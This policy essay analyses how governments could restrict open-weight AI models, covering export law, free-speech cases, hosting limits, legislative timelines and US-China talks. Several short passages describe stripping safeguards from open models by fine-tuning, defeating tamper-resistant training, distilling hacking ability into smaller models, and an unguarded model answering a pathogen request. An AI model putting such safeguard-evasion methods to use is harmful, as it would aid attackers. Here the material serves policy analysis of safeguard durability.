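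DeepSeek's next releases could help show whether safety or revenue motivates any decision to withhold model weights. If the company withheld the weights of an unremarkable model because it was too good at chemistry, that would suggest a safety motive, since the commercial gain would be small. If it withheld only its best-selling models and kept the safety analysis private, outsiders could not tell which motive was decisive.

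## What a restriction can still reach after release

DeepSeek's committee makes its decision while the company still holds the only copy of the weights. After publication, a restriction has to bind someone else, such as the sites that store the weights, the companies that run them or the people who use them. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, November 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on whom the government restricts.

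### Six places to act

| Where the government acts | What it can stop | Whom it misses | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before publication | The release and every later copy | Developers abroad | They never get the model |
| Download sites | Easy access to the weights | People who have a copy or find one elsewhere | Researchers and small firms lose a trusted source |
| Hosting providers and cloud companies | Use of large models on rented computers | Foreign hosts, and small models at home | Higher prices and identity checks |
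| Chips | Training of successors, and use on a large scale | People who own chips or rent them abroad | Scarcer computing power |
| Business users | Open commercial use | Criminals | Fewer and more expensive models |
| Harmful acts | Some attacks, through deterrence and arrest | Attackers abroad or whom police cannot identify | Almost none |

Stopping the developer from releasing a model is the only measure that keeps the weights private, but it also burdens lawful users the most. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, would therefore rarely allow it. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, he would require clear evidence that a release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. A ban would fail this test if people just switched to a comparable foreign model. According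 to an August 2026 article in Just Security, they would do so if the United States shut down its own open-weight development.

A download site can delete a model's page and use a digital fingerprint to recognise exact copies. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and a file-sharing network has no company that a government can order to remove copies.

Hosting providers are easier to regulate. A company that sells access to Kimi K3 knows which model it is running and can watch for abuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should recognise that such firms are often well placed to act. A cloud company that rents out bare computers knows much less, because it does not normally inspect what its customers load. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers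 and report certain large training runs, but never finalised it.

Chip controls don't affect weights that are already public, though they can slow the training of the next model. Amodei objected in July that a ban on business use mostly affects people who were not going to commit crimes. Such a ban would affect many of these people, since Chinese models processed roughly 61% of the text on the routing service OpenRouter by mid-2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

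Buytaert wants to divide responsibility among several parties, as governments do with cars. Manufacturers certify that vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and bars can be liable for serving drunk people who later cause harm. For AI, developers would test their models, download sites would check where files came from, companies that build products would limit what a model can do without human approval, and users would be held responsible for deliberate misuse. This should prevent many accidents, but it would work less well against a criminal who modifies a private copy of a model, connects it to hacking tools and uses it without involving the developer, a download site or a product company.

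### Why export law lets go of published weights

American export law covers sending controlled technology abroad and sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* explains that the second is called a deemed export. The law generally excludes technology that is already "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Weights on a public website fit this description. The forum essay *The Open Weight Paradox* attributes the gap in the Biden administration's rule on model weights to this exclusion.

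The exclusion is based on practical limits as well as concern for free speech. An export licence depends on knowing who will receive the technology and why, and a developer who posts a file publicly can know neither. According to an article in Just Security, controls on open models would require developers to check their customers' identities, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

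The government could narrow the exclusion. In 2020 the Commerce Department did so for certain files that machines can use to make guns. Those files remain under export control even after someone posts them online. They still circulate, but the government can penalize people who publish them.

The government has more power before publication. The June order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority for it plausible. But Harvard Law Review noted that it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad prompts its model and gets an answer. Giving foreigners the weights themselves looks much more like an export. A letter forbidding an American company to publish its weights would avoid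 that question, but no court has settled whether the exclusion or the Constitution protects the act of publishing.

Export law also does little to restrict Chinese models, since an American who downloads Kimi K3 is importing it. But export law can still cover what people do with a model. According to another Just Security article, models can probably generate technical information that is under export control, whether or not the government restricts the weights.

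### The encryption cases of the 1990s

If model weights count as speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, a ban on publishing them has to meet a much higher standard than a ban on an unsafe product. The closest precedents concern encryption, which the US government once treated as a weapon under its export rules.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program, and the State Department refused him permission to publish it. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled in his favor, holding that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech in this case because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas to each other. The court expressly declined to extend this to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model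 Weights*, notes that the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before it could rule again. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have followed its reasoning.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that encryption source code was protected, but said judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did. *Corley* may be the most useful of these cases to a government that wants to restrict weights. The publisher lost in *Corley*, which people often leave out when they summarise all these cases as "code is speech".

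### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein thinks weights are not speech. Unlike source code, which engineers discuss with each other, weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and nobody communicates by exchanging them. They mainly instruct a machine, which makes them more like object code. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who publishes weights as a protest against regulation. He also accepts that a restriction might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all. But most people, he points out, use models through a service and do not need the weights. A hospital that cannot send its records to another company may need them.

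Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that language models are speech. He regards the weights as data that represent a huge collection of human writing, which the developer chose and weighted much as an editor does. The Supreme Court protected the curation of other people's speech in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). He does not think it matters that people cannot read the numbers, since nobody can read the raw data of a digital photograph or music file either. In his view, a law on the size of a model would be like a law on the resolution of an image.

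The comparison with music has a weakness, because a music file reproduces a particular work for a listener, while a model can also break into a computer. A rule against publishing a model that is very good at hacking would target that ability, as the order in *Corley* targeted the unlocking of DVDs. The argument from music is stronger against a rule that targets what a model writes, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

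Users may have rights of their own. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues for protecting AI outputs partly because Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A ban on downloading Chinese models could face a similar challenge. Salib (2024) argues, by contrast, that a model's answers are nobody's speech, because neither the developer nor the user thought of them. But he accepts that rules on tools people use to speak deserve some scrutiny.

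### What a licensing system would need

Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens. When the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it lost because it could not show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. That outcome suggests a court order is unlikely to work against weights that are already circulating.

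A licensing system would face a different test. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour approval rules for dangerous models and set out four safeguards that courts require when officials license speech:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- a chance to challenge the decision in court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

Courts do not require these if the rule is content-neutral and regulates only the time, place or manner of speech. Mark and Scher think weights probably are not speech, but advise lawmakers to plan as if they were. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) likewise concluded in October that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections because the status of weights is unclear.

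Besides following the procedural safeguards, the government would have to justify the restriction itself. A rule that targets content must pass strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling interest and restrict little more than necessary. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, a lower standard that requires the rule to be substantially related to an important interest. Mark and Scher expect a mixture of the two, because testers judge a model partly by the text it produces.

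Mark and Scher think *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) helps regulators. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two listed terrorist groups, without proof that either was planning an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think a court might similarly accept the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons but find the danger of losing human control over AI too speculative.

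A licensing rule would therefore have a reasonable chance in court if officials could refuse a licence only after a model gave substantial help in a defined weapons test. A rule based only on training compute would be easier to administer but harder to defend as narrow, since compute is only a rough guide to danger. The government would also need evidence that releasing the model would add to existing risk, because the developer would point to comparable Chinese models.

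The administration's present approach would not meet the requirements if it were mandatory. Its testing framework is still unpublished, and Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that this leaves even the models it covers unclear. The June letter to Anthropic never appeared in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review. Mark and Scher say agencies would need a new law from Congress to license models. The reported Senate bill would at least allow a challenge in court.

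### How much memory a model needs

Whether a hosting rule works depends largely on the size of the model. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer normally has to hold all its weights in memory. The memory in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight. Developers often compress weights to 4 bits, so Kimi K3 would need

(2.8 × 10¹²) × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or about 1.4 terabytes.

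A model with 30 billion parameters would need

(3 × 10¹⁰) × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.5 × 10¹⁰ bytes, or about 15 gigabytes.

Both figures leave out the extra memory a model needs while it runs. Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's weights alone would fill ten of these chips. The smaller model fits on a good gaming graphics card with 24 or 32 gigabytes.

Storing a large model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3's weights would fit on an ordinary external hard disk, and a home connection of 100 megabits a second could download them in about 31 hours. A rule for hosting providers cannot stop people from keeping a copy, but most would have to rent computers to use it. A government can require the companies in its territory that rent out computers to refuse the model or to check who is asking for it. But states and rich criminal groups can buy the hardware, and others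 can rent it abroad.

The rule becomes less effective as small models improve. Anyone with Kimi K3's weights and enough computing power can have the model produce worked examples of hacking and train a 30-billion-parameter model on them. When someone distils a closed model this way, its developer may notice the flood of requests and close the account, but nobody is monitoring requests to a model that runs on private machines. A distilled model is usually weaker than the original, but it may be good enough for a particular kind of attack.

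Leicht expects today's frontier risks to reach open models on consumer hardware eventually, unless somebody intervenes. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that can run on a single gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on general benchmarks. The lag in hacking may well be longer, since open models do worst on long attacks. If that lag is around a year, a hosting rule gains about a year for each new level of ability.

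Relying on home computers would still limit the scale of attacks. The ARTEX hacking program used about 1.4 billion input tokens in one intrusion. If a home computer reads 5,000 tokens a second, which is only a guess, it would need a little over three days to read that many. Two hundred such intrusions in 11 days, roughly VAPOR PANDA's pace, would take about 60 computers running without a break, which an organised gang could assemble but a teenager could not.

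### When a rule has to be ready

Open models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking, according to the British tests. Governments have usually taken longer than that to act.

| Process | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | First proposal, April 2021 | Power to stop a model, August 2026 | 63 months |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Power to stop a model, August 2026 | 38 months |
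| US study of open weights | Executive order, October 2023 | Report advising no restriction, July 2024 | 9 months |
| Chinese export licences | Talks with companies, June 2026 | Not final by early December 2026 | More than 5 months |
| US order to Anthropic | Reported warning, 11 June 2026 | Letter, 12 June 2026 | About a day |

Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous ability on 1 January. An open model will match it between 1 May and 1 August. If officials need two months to test the open model and reach a decision, the review must begin between 1 March and 1 June, and the rule must be in force by then. Lawmakers would therefore have two to five months after the first warning, which is too little time for any of the legislation in the table.

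For the jump in hacking ability in April 2026, the same calculation gives a deadline between June and September. The European Union's powers took effect within that range, on 2 August, but only because the EU had begun work years before anyone knew what the models of 2026 would do. China's temporary registration requirement came on 16 October, after the latest possible deadline.

The order to Anthropic came quickly because it used an existing law, but for open weights, speed helps only before publication. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports 11 days between the announcement of Kimi K3 and the release of its weights. With the first seven spent on testing, officials could hardly have made a careful decision in the remaining four, let alone given Moonshot time to go to court.

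A government that wants to stop dangerous releases has to pass the law, hire the testers and require advance notice before it knows which model will be dangerous. It can leave the thresholds for later, as long as someone does set them. Mark and Scher worry that even an agency with the right powers might make rules too slowly to keep up.

### Do bans bind only the law-abiding?

The most common objection to restricting published weights is that criminals will ignore the restriction. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the journalist Tony Peng as saying that an American ban on such weights would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises a similar question about whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability or only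 who can use it easily.

MacCarthy answers that people say the same about guns, but that gun bans have improved public safety. Governments also outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, though some people break those laws. He thinks bad actors would need a site such as Hugging Face or a big cloud company, both of which American law can reach. He expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would not want to go. He thinks the real gap is facilities and customers abroad.

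The comparison with guns makes his case look stronger than it is, because each gun has to be made and moved, while a model can be copied a million times. Pirated films are a closer comparison, and they remain easy to find. But making a model harder to get still helps, because many people who would misuse it are not very determined. If 1,000 people would use a model for fraud and a ban deterred 900 of them, there would be much less fraud. The same ban would do less to prevent a pandemic, because one attacker is enough to start one, and the people a ban fails to deter are likely to be the most capable.

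MacCarthy also argues that open models should undergo safety reviews even though users can remove the safeguards. He reports that a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI asked an open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. He does not say whether the answer would have worked. He points out that fine-tuning can weaken closed models too. However, the developer of a closed model usually controls the fine-tuning service and can shut it off. Reviewing an open model is still worthwhile if reviewers test what it can do with its safeguards removed and officials can act on the results before the model's release.

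### Alternatives to a ban

It would help if developers could publish a model that nobody can turn into a weapon. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues tried to do this by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learned to resist them (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attack could defeat such defences (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). They warned that tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are, because an attacker can try methods the developer did not think of.

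Removing dangerous material from the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data without texts relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, and the filtering did not noticeably weaken their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were also much smaller than Kimi K3, and the method is poorly suited to preventing hacking, because a model that writes good software has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

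A developer can also delay the weights or release them in stages. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access that open a model further as evidence of its safety accumulates. The Manhattan Institute believes that regular American releases could be strong enough to compete with Chinese models and still safe enough to publish, though it admits that the range of capability that meets both conditions may be narrow. Delay is most useful against hacking, because defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws. It is less useful against biological threats, since a few months will not produce a vaccine for a pathogen that nobody has identified. Delay also achieves little if another developer publishes a similar model in the meantime.

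Stronger defences do not depend on any developer's cooperation. Truth on the Market supports a mix of open and closed models so that defensive AI tools can spread widely. Governments can pay for repairs to poorly maintained open-source software that hospitals and power companies use. Companies that make DNA to order can check what they are making and for whom. This check works whether an attacker used a closed model, a Chinese open-weight model or a textbook, but attackers can still buy from companies that skip it.

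## Why governments have not agreed on a common rule

A national limit on open weights fails when people can download a similar model from abroad, just as a check on DNA orders fails when a buyer can find a less strict seller. A common rule would prevent this. Governments have signed several international statements on AI since 2023, but none limits what a developer may publish.

### The summits, the scientists and the UN

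In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England warning that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not mention open weights.

The nearest thing to a limit came from companies at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. Meta, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which all publish open weights, were among the sixteen, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks in time for the following summit in Paris.

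The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds. It calls for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", so a reader can stress either openness or safety, security and trustworthiness. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it.

A year later both countries endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, as did China, France, the EU and more than 80 other countries. It drew so many signatories partly because it commits them to little. They agreed that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate" can help AI systems spread across an economy, but the declaration does not discuss publishing the weights of a frontier model. On security, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

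The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio led with more than 100 experts to advise governments, says open-weight models benefit people with few resources. It also warns that nobody can recall these models once they are released, and that their safeguards are easier to remove than those of closed models. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies, so it proposes no limit on open-weight models.

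The United Nations has divided the work in the same way. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The resolution lists the development of open AI models among the dialogue's subjects, but neither body has the power to restrict a model's release.

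### "Strong security assurance"

The most specific international text on open models is a statement from a ministerial meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Chengdu on 23 July 2026 (APEC, 2026). Ministers from its 21 members, including the United States and China, encouraged governments to support "open-source models and projects that employ strong security assurance". A separate APEC forum on AI repeated the sentence the next day.

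The British and American institutes published their test of Kimi K3 on the same day. The model had attempted every kind of attack the testers requested. The ministers did not define "strong security assurance" or say who should decide whether a model like this has it. The sentence also only sets a condition on which projects governments should support, so a developer who ignored it could still publish.

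Counterpoint analyst Wei Sun thinks the wording of the APEC ministers' statement gives hesitant governments a way to test and verify open models before using them, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the meeting, called it the first ministerial APEC statement on AI to secure cooperation on open source. Both readings are fair, but there is much less support in the statement for the newspaper's claim that governments are "tightening their grip" on AI. The ministers also acknowledge in it that their countries have different approaches to AI policy.

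APEC's leaders added little when they met in Shenzhen in November. China had been expected to make AI regulation one of the two main themes of its year as chair, but ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) found that the leaders' 23-point text only praised APEC's efforts to advance the discussion. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) gives a more favorable account, describing a four-year roadmap that includes AI governance. It also notes that APEC's commitments are voluntary and that it works by consensus, so a single member can block stricter wording.

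### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China matter more than any of these forums, because their companies build nearly all the models in question. Their talks have a poor record. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended a 2024 meeting in Switzerland. They said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese see American proposals to limit any capability "as being a trap". Later that year the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

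Sullivan says the Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed the American and Chinese governments in the spring of 2026. American media reported that officials planned to use the May summit in Beijing to discuss the misuse of open-source tools by criminals and terrorists. Neither government has confirmed this, according to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026).

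In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. Publishing a dangerous model might not count as one, since nothing has gone wrong yet when the file goes online.

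Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has happened. He thinks the US and China should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. For open weights, that is the only useful time to act. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the subject two weeks earlier. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". But the US government had already exempted open-weight models from its own testing programme, so it would have little experience of testing them to share.

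The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced an agreement on a different matter, that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xi also called for the United States and China to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Reports differ on Trump's position. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that he told APEC the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, while Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report that he said both leaders want regulations.

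The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the dialogue's next session would be on 27 November. No result was publicly known by early December, and no published text from the talks mentions open weights. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Who would pay for a limit

A rule against publishing dangerous weights does no harm to the leader in closed models, and may even help it by removing a free competitor. The rule hurts companies that publish because they are behind, including Chinese labs, which had a great deal to lose by 2026. Global Times' *Participants stress need to ensure tech dividends benefit all Asia-Pacific economies* (2026) reports a Chinese ministry's figure of more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of open-source models, the most in the world. That figure includes repeated and automated downloads, so it is a poor measure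 of how many people use the models, but it does show how much the ministry values them.

An American proposal to limit open weights would therefore look to Beijing much as export controls did in 2024. Sarah Beran, a former American diplomat who worked on China, says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that in AI talks generally, each side fears being held back and fears that the other will use AI "as a cudgel". United Daily News reports that officials were preparing the AI dialogue within the two countries' trade negotiations, with Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng in charge. Because the same people bargain over tariffs and chips, either side could easily suspect that a safety proposal is really about trade.

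For countries without a leading developer, open weights are insurance against a foreign government cutting off their access to AI. The American order that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed them that this could happen.

India has responded by paying for computing power so that local companies such as Sarvam can train their own models. As host of the New Delhi summit, it also made "democratizing AI resources" one of the declaration's main themes. The signatories stressed affordability and access, and a ban on publishing the best free models would reduce both.

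France is in a different position because it is home to Mistral, a company that releases open-weight models. The French government resisted binding rules during the AI Act negotiations and hosted the 2025 Paris summit, whose declaration put "open" first in its list of qualities AI should have. A Mistral model that runs on French computers is useful to a French ministry because no foreign government can switch it off.

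A government-backed programme in Singapore develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages, and has based versions of it on open weights from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Xinhua's *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (2026) reports that SEA-LION runs the chatbot on a Jakarta-based learning platform for the region. As long as companies in both the United States and China publish weights, Singapore can change suppliers. A joint restriction would take away that choice for the most advanced models.

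The insurance argument is limited, though, because nobody can take back weights that India or Singapore has already downloaded. A rule on future releases would leave them with ageing models, which is less serious than losing a service overnight. And a rule confined to models that substantially help with weapons or major cyberattacks would not affect a language tutor in Bangkok. These countries may reasonably doubt that it would stay that narrow, since Washington and Beijing would probably decide which models it covered.

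### One model under three kinds of law

Even governments that worried about the same model would have trouble writing a common rule, because they classify open weights differently in law. The European Union treats a model as a product that must be safe for its market. China's draft rules treat it as a technology export. The United States has a voluntary testing programme that excludes open weights.

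| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Product safety | Voluntary testing | Export control (draft) |
| Test for coverage | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | Hacking ability, with open weights exempt | 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking |
| Kimi K3's position | Systemic-risk model if its training passed the threshold or the Commission designates it | Outside the programme | Over the size threshold, but exempt because its weights are already public |
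| When the weights came out in late July | Duties in force, but no power yet to enforce them | Programme unfinished | No draft yet |
| What officials can still do | Demand information, order withdrawal, impose fines | Sanction Moonshot or pursue the chip case | License its successor and its unpublished code |

The compute used to train Moonshot's Kimi K3 is not public. If it was close to Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese runs, the model passed the European compute threshold but stayed far below the Chinese one. China's draft, had it existed then, would still have covered the model because of its number of parameters. European law does not use parameter count as a threshold for systemic risk.

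The differences would remain even if all three governments adopted the same numbers. A Chinese export licence records that the commerce ministry allowed a technology to leave the country, so a European official cannot use it to judge whether the model is safe. An American test of hacking ability does not measure biological risk. The governments would have to assess the same thing before they could rely on each other's decisions.

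### Who would check

No organisation has powers over AI models comparable to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to count nuclear material. The international network of AI safety institutes runs joint tests, but China is not a member and the network cannot require anyone to give it access.

Verification is usually a serious obstacle to arms control, since a country can hide a weapon. Open weights are an exception because a developer that broke a rule against publishing would do so in public, and anybody with the hardware could download the model and test it. The Wire China argues for choosing open weights as a subject for American-Chinese cooperation because researchers anywhere can inspect them, which removes the need for "blind trust".

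The argument is right that breaches would not be hard to notice without an inspector, but it overlooks the stage that matters most, before publication, when they would be hard to prevent. To check a model then, a foreign inspector would need access to one of the company's most valuable secrets. A government could also claim that a release was a theft or a leak. And each side would want to know that the other was not keeping a stronger closed model for its army, which inspecting published weights cannot reveal.

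### An illustrative game

Experts disagree about marginal risk, and the disagreement gets worse when several countries release open-weight models. Suppose an American and a Chinese model are equally good at hacking. American officials can truthfully say that restricting their model would achieve little because criminals would use the Chinese one, and Chinese officials can say the same about theirs. Yet restricting both might prevent a lot of harm, even though each model's marginal risk is small.

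A table with invented numbers shows how this can lead to deadlock. Countries A and B each have a developer that could publish a dangerous open-weight model. Publishing is worth 3 points to a country's industry, plus another 2 if the other country restricts, because its developer then takes the other developer's customers. Each country loses 4 points to misuse if only one model is available and 5 if both are, since a criminal who has one gains little from the other. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's.

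| Illustrative payoffs | B restricts | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |
| A publishes | 1, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B publishes, A gets −4 by restricting and 3 − 5 = −2 by publishing. If B restricts, A gets 0 by restricting and 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 by publishing. Publishing is better for A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both publish and get −2 each, although each would get 0 if both restricted.

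The result depends heavily on the two models being close substitutes. If A's model caused 4 of the 5 points of harm, A could restrict alone and reduce the harm to 1, for a result of −1 instead of −2. China is closer to this position than the United States because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. American officials who say that restricting alone is pointless therefore have a better argument than Chinese officials would have making the same claim.

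Without the extra 2 points for taking the rival's customers, a country that published alone would get 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets when both restrict. Both countries would then have an interest in keeping an agreement, but each would still need to trust the other. If A thinks B will restrict with probability *p*, restricting gives A an average of −4(1 − *p*), and publishing gives −*p* − 2(1 − *p*). Restricting is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. After the meeting in Switzerland and the accusations against Moonshot, neither government seems likely to be that confident.

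A shared fear of misuse at home could make a joint restriction easier to keep, but it would not make either country willing to go first. If the customers are put back and the harm to both countries rises by 2 points in every case where a model is published, publishing alone gives 5 − 6 = −1, so neither country gains by breaking an agreement. However, if B publishes anyway, A still does better by publishing too (−4) than by restricting alone (−6). The fear also has to be mutual, because if only A becomes more afraid, B still gains 1 point by breaking the agreement.

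Mythos Preview is some evidence that fear can bring rival governments to negotiate, since it brought the United States and China back to talks despite their suspicion of each other. But Mythos Preview is a closed American model, and it endangered computers in both countries. VAPOR PANDA, the group linked to China, carried out the best-documented attacks with an open-weight model. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent calls Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and offers the American technological lead as the best defence. He was describing a threat from a rival, and a country does not usually expect its rival to fear that threat too.

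If criminals used an open-weight model to attack hospitals in both the United States and China, both governments would have a reason to agree on a rule. The Wire China predicts that a serious incident with an open-weight model would cause a public backlash in both countries, and argues that officials should agree on norms before open models have their "Chernobyl Moment".

The table leaves out closed models, which also help criminals, and third countries, whose developers could publish after A and B had stopped. It also treats publication as a single decision, although developers release new models every few months. Repeated releases favour an agreement, because A would see a violation at once and could respond by publishing its next model. Industry would lose less than 3 points under a narrow rule. If publishing were worth less than 1 point, either country would do better to restrict even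 if the other did not.

### Is agreement forming anyway?

Governments and companies already share a vocabulary, which some people see as the start of a common rule. DeepSeek's policy, for example, covers almost the same four risks as the EU's Code of Practice.

The state-linked Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the prospects for cooperation between China and the United States had improved over a few months. The first aim it lists for their November dialogue is a common way to classify and grade AI risks. It argues that the two governments cannot coordinate anything else until they agree on what a "major risk" is. It also calls for deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that his state could try out cooperation with China first if Washington was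 slow.

Informal talks support this view more than the official texts do. Diplomats call meetings between experts "Track Two", and governments sometimes use them to try out ideas. Retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan told KPBS that the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was possible only because of years of quiet Track Two discussions. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, attended several such meetings in China in the summer of 2026 and called them very substantive.

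But categories of risk are easier to agree on than limits. Two governments can agree that help with biological weapons is a major risk and still disagree about how much help is too much, and the EU's Code and DeepSeek's policy have no numerical limit in common. Shanahan's example is also less encouraging than it sounds, because it took years of talks to agree that humans should control nuclear weapons, even though no company lost customers as a result, and open-weight models catch up with closed ones in months.

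Developers' own policies could spread faster than a treaty. If Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai adopted rules like DeepSeek's, most of the strongest open-weight models would be reviewed for dangers before release, without any agreement between governments. But the companies face the same competitive pressure as the countries. A company that publishes its model while its competitors hold back wins their users, and unlike a government, it does not have to pay for the damage to hospitals.

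### Is a common rule necessary?

Others think governments should stop seeking a common rule. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an AI arms-control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, governments might do more good by putting their effort into other work, such as repairing vulnerable software. Different national rules also let governments learn from each other's mistakes, while a bad global rule would be hard to escape.

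This argument is persuasive for most hacking, because each country can defend its own networks and suffers much of the damage if it fails to. It is weaker for pathogens. Someone could use a model from one country in a laboratory in a second, and cause an outbreak that spreads to a third that had taken every precaution. For this reason, Amodei singled out biological testing as something China might agree to.

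A useful agreement would not need all 87 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, because very few governments have jurisdiction over a company that could publish weights near the frontier. The United States and China have jurisdiction over most of these companies. They could begin by promising to test whether such models can help with biological weapons before anyone publishes them, and to tell each other when one fails. They would not have to settle their disputes over chips, distillation or hacking first. But American officials would have to bring open-weight models back into the testing programme they removed them from in August.
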